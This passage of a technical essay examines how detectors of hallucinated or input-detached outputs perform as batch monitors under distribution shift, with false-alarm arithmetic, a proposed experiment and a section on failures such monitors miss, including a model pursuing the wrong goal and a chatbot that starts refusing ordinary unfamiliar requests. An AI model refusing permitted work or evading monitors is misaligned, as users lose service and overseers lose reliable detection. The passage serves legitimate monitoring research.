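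The probability that the detector flags an output is 0.9d + 0.0356(1 − d), where d is the rate of detached outputs. For d = 0.01 this gives 4.4%, and for d = 0.33 it gives 32.1%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of unfamiliar input by only about 7, not 33:

| Share of traffic that is unfamiliar | After a confirmed hallucination | After a flag from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 7% |
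| 10% | 79% | 45% |

### Counting flags in a batch

An operator can learn much more by counting the flags in a batch. In 200 outputs, the detector would raise about 9 flags if all the inputs were familiar and about 64 if all were unfamiliar. Suppose the operator sounds an alarm at 20 flags. If the outputs are independent, about one in 1,600 familiar batches would set off a false alarm, or about three false alarms per million outputs. Nearly every fully unfamiliar batch would set off the alarm.

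Reading the flagged outputs would be a second check. About 59 of the 64 in the unfamiliar batch would really be detached, compared with about two of the nine in the familiar batch.

The method is much less sensitive when only part of the batch is unfamiliar. With 20 unfamiliar inputs among the 200, the expected number of flags is about 14, and fewer than one such batch in ten would reach 20 flags. The operator would need a batch of about 1,400 to put the expected count five standard deviations above normal. If only 1% of the traffic were unfamiliar, the operator would need about 140,000 outputs. The share of flagged outputs would then rise only from 4.4% to 4.7%, and a small change in the detector's false positive rate could produce the same rise.

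These figures come from different models. Wang and Sennrich's had seen only medical text, while the detector's error rates come from one trained on a broad mixture. The size of the shift's effect matters even more. If a new subject raised the rate of detached outputs only from 1% to 2%, the expected number of flags would rise from about 9 to 11, which no operator would notice. The multilingual models discussed earlier did not hallucinate appreciably more on medical text, so a batch count would probably have missed the change.

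The 90% recall also applies only to fully detached outputs, whereas Wang and Sennrich counted any translation that was inadequate and at least partly fluent. When set to catch 90% of hallucinations of all types, the detector had a false positive rate of 47.56%. The expected counts in a batch of 200 then become 96 and 123. The gap is still almost four standard deviations, but a flag on a single output is very weak evidence.

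However, Guerreiro and colleagues measured these false positive rates on translations they had selected because they looked suspicious, so ordinary translations should cause fewer false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary translations and still caught 90% of the fully detached ones, one flag in 12 would be correct in the million-output example, instead of one in 41.

The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent. But sentences come grouped in documents, and one badly scanned page could produce 20 flags. An operator should therefore base the alarm threshold on the variation between real batches of familiar text, which is probably wider than the formula predicts.

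The weakest assumption is that the detector makes the same errors on unfamiliar text. In Ren and colleagues' summaries, the correlation between the model's confidence and human ratings fell from 0.26 on BBC articles to 0.07 on dialogues. Darrin and colleagues found that, by one measure of quality, the most probable translations were better than the others on familiar text but worse on unfamiliar text. Detectors that learn from examples have a similar weakness. When Vazhentsev and colleagues left a dataset out of their detector's training data, one version's score on questions about common misconceptions fell from 0.35 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

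Errors that change with the input can also make a batch alarm more sensitive. The telephone calls in Waldendorf and colleagues' speech test caused so many false alarms that counting alarms across a batch would have revealed the shift immediately. But the count would no longer have measured detachment, and it might have risen just as much on calls the model transcribed perfectly.

A detector that looks for unfamiliar input may do as well as a detachment score on a batch. Hofmann and colleagues' translation detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and, averaged over eight collections, 30% of unfamiliar ones. In a batch of 200, that is 10 flags if the inputs are familiar and 60 if they are unfamiliar, almost the same as the 9 and 64 above. The number of flags for unfamiliar inputs varies widely by collection, from about 12 for the 2014 news to about 147 for IT text. The two calculations use different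 models and texts, so they do not show which detector is better. A detachment score needs a direct comparison with this simpler detector before anyone can call it an improvement.

### Failures that leave the input in control

Some failures under distribution shift would not raise the number of flags, because the wrong output still depends fully on the input. One example is *Mutter* translated as "mother" in a machine manual. Darrin and colleagues give another, in which a model for translating Spanish received a Catalan sentence and copied it unchanged.

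A model that skilfully pursues the wrong goal is even harder to detect. Suppose a program learns to pay invoices from examples in which the largest number on the page is always the amount due. A new supplier also prints the customer's credit limit, which is larger than the amount due, on each invoice. The program still finds the largest number and fills in the payment form correctly, but it pays the credit limit. Its output depends on the input just as it did in training, rather than reverting to a default, and an input monitor might not flag the invoice as unusual.

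The opposite error occurs when a model correctly gives the same answer to many different inputs. A chatbot may refuse a thousand different harmful requests in identical words. A detector that looks for repeated outputs, or for wording that depends little on the details of the request, could flag all of them. If 10% of a batch of 200 requests led to such refusals, those 20 flags alone would set off the alarm. A sudden wave of harmful requests is a real change in the inputs, but the model is handling it as its developers intended. The operator could exclude known refusals from the count, but would then miss a model that has begun to refuse ordinary requests because they are unfamiliar.

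### When a warning is early

Onyshchuk and colleagues proposed an alarm partway through a sentence, which would be early enough that a system could stop and retry that output. But for an operator facing a gradual shift, a warning is early if it arrives while the model's error rate is still acceptable.

A detached output is itself a serious error, so counting such outputs can never give a warning before any harm occurs. At best, it gives a warning before the error rate exceeds what the operator will tolerate. Input detectors can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, but they also raise it for harmless shifts.

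The published rates do not show whether detachment comes early or late. Wang and Sennrich compared only the two ends of the scale, medical text and text from entirely different domains, where translation quality had already collapsed. Many paths could connect those two points. The invented example below compares two paths across five levels of shift, with the same serious error rate on both. The flags per batch of 200 are calculated from the detector's error rates above.

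| Level of shift | Serious errors | Detached (early path) | Flags | Detached (late path) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 9 | 1% | 9 |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 24 | 1% | 9 |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 38 | 3% | 12 |
| 3 | 40% | 26% | 52 | 12% | 28 |
| 4 | 60% | 33% | 64 | 33% | 64 |

If the operator tolerates up to 15% serious errors and sets the alarm to go off at 20 flags, it goes off at level 1 on the early path, in time to act. On the late path it usually goes off at level 3, when 40% of outputs are already seriously wrong. The model trained on TED talks may be an example of the late path, since its translations became much worse outside its domain but seldom turned into hallucinations.

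An experiment could settle the matter for a given model by measuring quality and detachment at each level of a gradual shift:

1. Collect test texts at increasing distances from the training data, with reference translations for all of them. Measure the distance without using the translation model, for example by how easily a separate classifier can distinguish each set from the training text.
2. Fix in advance the highest acceptable error rate and the number of false alarms per thousand familiar batches.
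3. At each distance, have people count serious errors and detached outputs, and run the detector on many batches.
4. Record the distance at which most batches set off the alarm and the distance at which the error rate becomes unacceptable. The warning is early if the alarm comes first.
5. Give an input detector, the model's average confidence and a small sample of human-checked translations the same allowance of false alarms, and compare when each raises the alarm.

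The experimenter has to make each text less familiar as a whole. If a growing share of Koran verses were mixed into medical text, errors and detached outputs would rise together in fixed proportion. The result would depend only on the batch size and the chosen thresholds, and would not show whether a model's outputs become detached from its input before it starts to fail.

The same experiment could test a continuous score, such as the average source contribution. If translations detach from their input gradually, as the outputs of Kang, Setlur and colleagues' image models generally did, this average might begin to fall while the translations are still correct. A monitor could then give a warning before the first detached output appears, provided the fall is larger than the normal variation between kinds of familiar text.
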